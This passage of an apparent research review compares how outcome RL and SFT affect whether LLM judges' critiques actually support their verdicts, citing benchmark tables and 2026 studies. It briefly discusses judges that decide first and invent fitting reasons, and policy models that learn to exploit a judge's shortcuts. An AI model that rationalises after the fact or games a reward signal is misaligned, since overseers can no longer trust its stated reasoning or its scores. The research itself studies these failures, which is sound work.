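| 8B, PPE human votes | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE human votes | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Outcome RL made the 14B judge's reasons clearly worse but left the 8B judge's about as they were, so the decline isn't inevitable.

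A sound critique can also fail this check, because two people may prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice, since strong models seldom fail. Gemini 3 Pro itself has by far the lowest failure rates, between 2% and 6%, which suggests that the check partly measures resemblance to Gemini.

### Whether the critique supports the verdict

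A simpler check doesn't need reasons from humans. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a judge's critique and verdict, along with the answer and the criterion, and asked whether the critique supported the verdict. They measured the share of judgments that passed. This check would flag a judge like the GRPO version of *SageLM*, whose explanations contradicted its scores in 39 of 100 cases.

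But a judge could score 100% on this measure by always deciding first and then inventing reasons, which is the habit that Chen and colleagues wanted to remove. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judges scored higher in seven of eight settings when they gave the verdict before the critique, probably because a critique written afterwards can be made to fit the verdict. These judges were only prompted, so the results don't compare training methods.

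Sun and colleagues have a stricter version, which asks whether the claims that survive a fact check are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$ and a range from $L_k$ to $U_k$ for how far it favours answer A, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a verdict of A, the score assumes the worst case:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_k \omega_k L_k\right)$$

In the planet judgments, accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity a weight of 0.3. If the sound critique establishes that A wins on accuracy by at least 0.8 but establishes nothing about clarity, the worst case is $0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.26$, for a score of 0.63. If the faulty critique establishes only that A wins on clarity by at least 0.8, because its claim about accuracy fails the check, the worst case is $0.3 \times 0.8 - 0.7 = -0.46$, for a score of 0.27. A score below 0.5 means that the verified claims don't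 determine whether A is better.

### Are imitated critiques any better?

Most of this evidence can't answer that question. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and *R-Align* compare untrained models with models trained with different kinds of RL, and neither includes an SFT judge. Chen and colleagues started from an SFT judge and found that its critiques got worse after outcome RL. But they ran RL on 5,000 extra pairs, chosen for difficulty, and didn't run continued SFT on those pairs. RL is still the more likely cause, since training on more teacher-written evaluations probably wouldn't lower criterion accuracy.

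*R-Align* also offers an indirect comparison by testing the two 32B RM-R1 judges, one trained on written judgments before RL and the other on general reasoning. The two performed equally well on the benchmarks used in the RM-R1 paper. On HelpSteer3, however, 33% of the first judge's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, compared with 51% of the other's. Training on written judgments may therefore improve the critique even when it doesn't improve accuracy, though the starting models also differed.

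*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran SFT and RL on the same 8,500 pairs in August 2026. The SFT training texts were discussions in which several models judged a pair, argued over their disagreements and reached the correct verdict.

| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| SFT on discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO with fixed reward weights | 87.5 | 84.0 |
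| SFT, then their own RL method | 91.3 | 87.5 |

SFT supplied about three quarters of the final gain on RM-Bench. Plain GRPO with fixed reward weights lowered the RewardBench score and barely changed the RM-Bench score. The proposed method modifies GRPO by normalising each reward separately and adjusting the reward weights during training. Either change alone beat SFT by 0.2 to 1.9 points, and the two together did best. The scores exclude unreadable outputs, so fewer formatting failures can't directly explain the improvement.

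In all of these runs, the judge earned rewards for format, efficient discussion and "discussion quality" as well as for the outcome. The discussion-quality reward gives full marks when a simulated speaker changes its vote and the final verdict is right, so it doesn't assess the reasons either.

Qian and colleagues measure the quality of the discussions only for the finished judge, so they can't show how RL changed the discussions. They report that 91.0% of RewardBench discussions with a changed vote ended in the correct verdict, and compare this with 50% for random changes. But the judge was right on 91.3% of all RewardBench pairs, so the 91.0% would be impressive only if the pairs with changed votes were much harder than the rest, which is possible but untested.

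Critiques learned by imitation can be fluent and wrong. The SFT judge in the Chen experiment picked the wrong result on 41% of matched criteria. Teachers make these mistakes too: even when gpt-oss-120b judged HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, 38% of its rationales failed the *R-Align* check. A student that copied it perfectly would have the same fault.

Choosing SFT targets by their verdict leaves the reasons unchecked, as outcome RL does. Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments per pair and trained judges with SFT followed by DPO. They selected judgments by verdict alone in one version and also used scores for the quality of the reasons in the other. The version with reason scores did better on RM-Bench, by 2.7 points with Qwen3-8B and 3.7 with Llama-3.1-8B. That version could also learn from pairs where all eight verdicts were right, so it may have had more DPO examples. Even so, the result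 suggests that SFT needs a check on the reasons as much as RL does.

### When only the verdict is used

A bad critique does little harm if nobody reads it and the verdict is right. Someone who uses a judge to rank finished answers needs it to be accurate on similar answers. Zhang and colleagues found that small models trained on a judge's verdicts did best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the judge wrote its critique after the verdict, so the critique couldn't affect it.

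The argument is weaker when a judge is used to train another model over many steps, because that model can learn to produce whatever the judge's shortcut favours. Lai and colleagues used their judges to train Qwen3-8B. Outcome RL had raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but Qwen3-8B averaged 57.6 across eight benchmarks after training with that judge, compared with 58.1 after training with the untrained judge. The average was 59.7 with the judge that had also been rewarded for its reasons.

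They also report that the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons predicted these results far better than accuracy did, with correlations above 0.92 compared with 0.38 or less. These correlations come from only about seven judges, and the judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much on that test set. Liu and colleagues, whose judges learned from gpt-oss-120b, also suspect that supervising the reasoning is critical for training other models, though their distilled judges could still be exploited.

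*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests how well critiques from two 7B judges guide revisions. One judge was trained with outcome RL, and the other was also rewarded for matching human critiques. Both critiqued the same answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the answers using only those critiques. On coding problems, 82.3% of the revised answers were correct with the first judge's critiques and 87.2% with the second's. The coding set is small, so the gap is only about eight problems, but revisions based on the second judge's critiques also scored higher on mathematics and open-ended questions.
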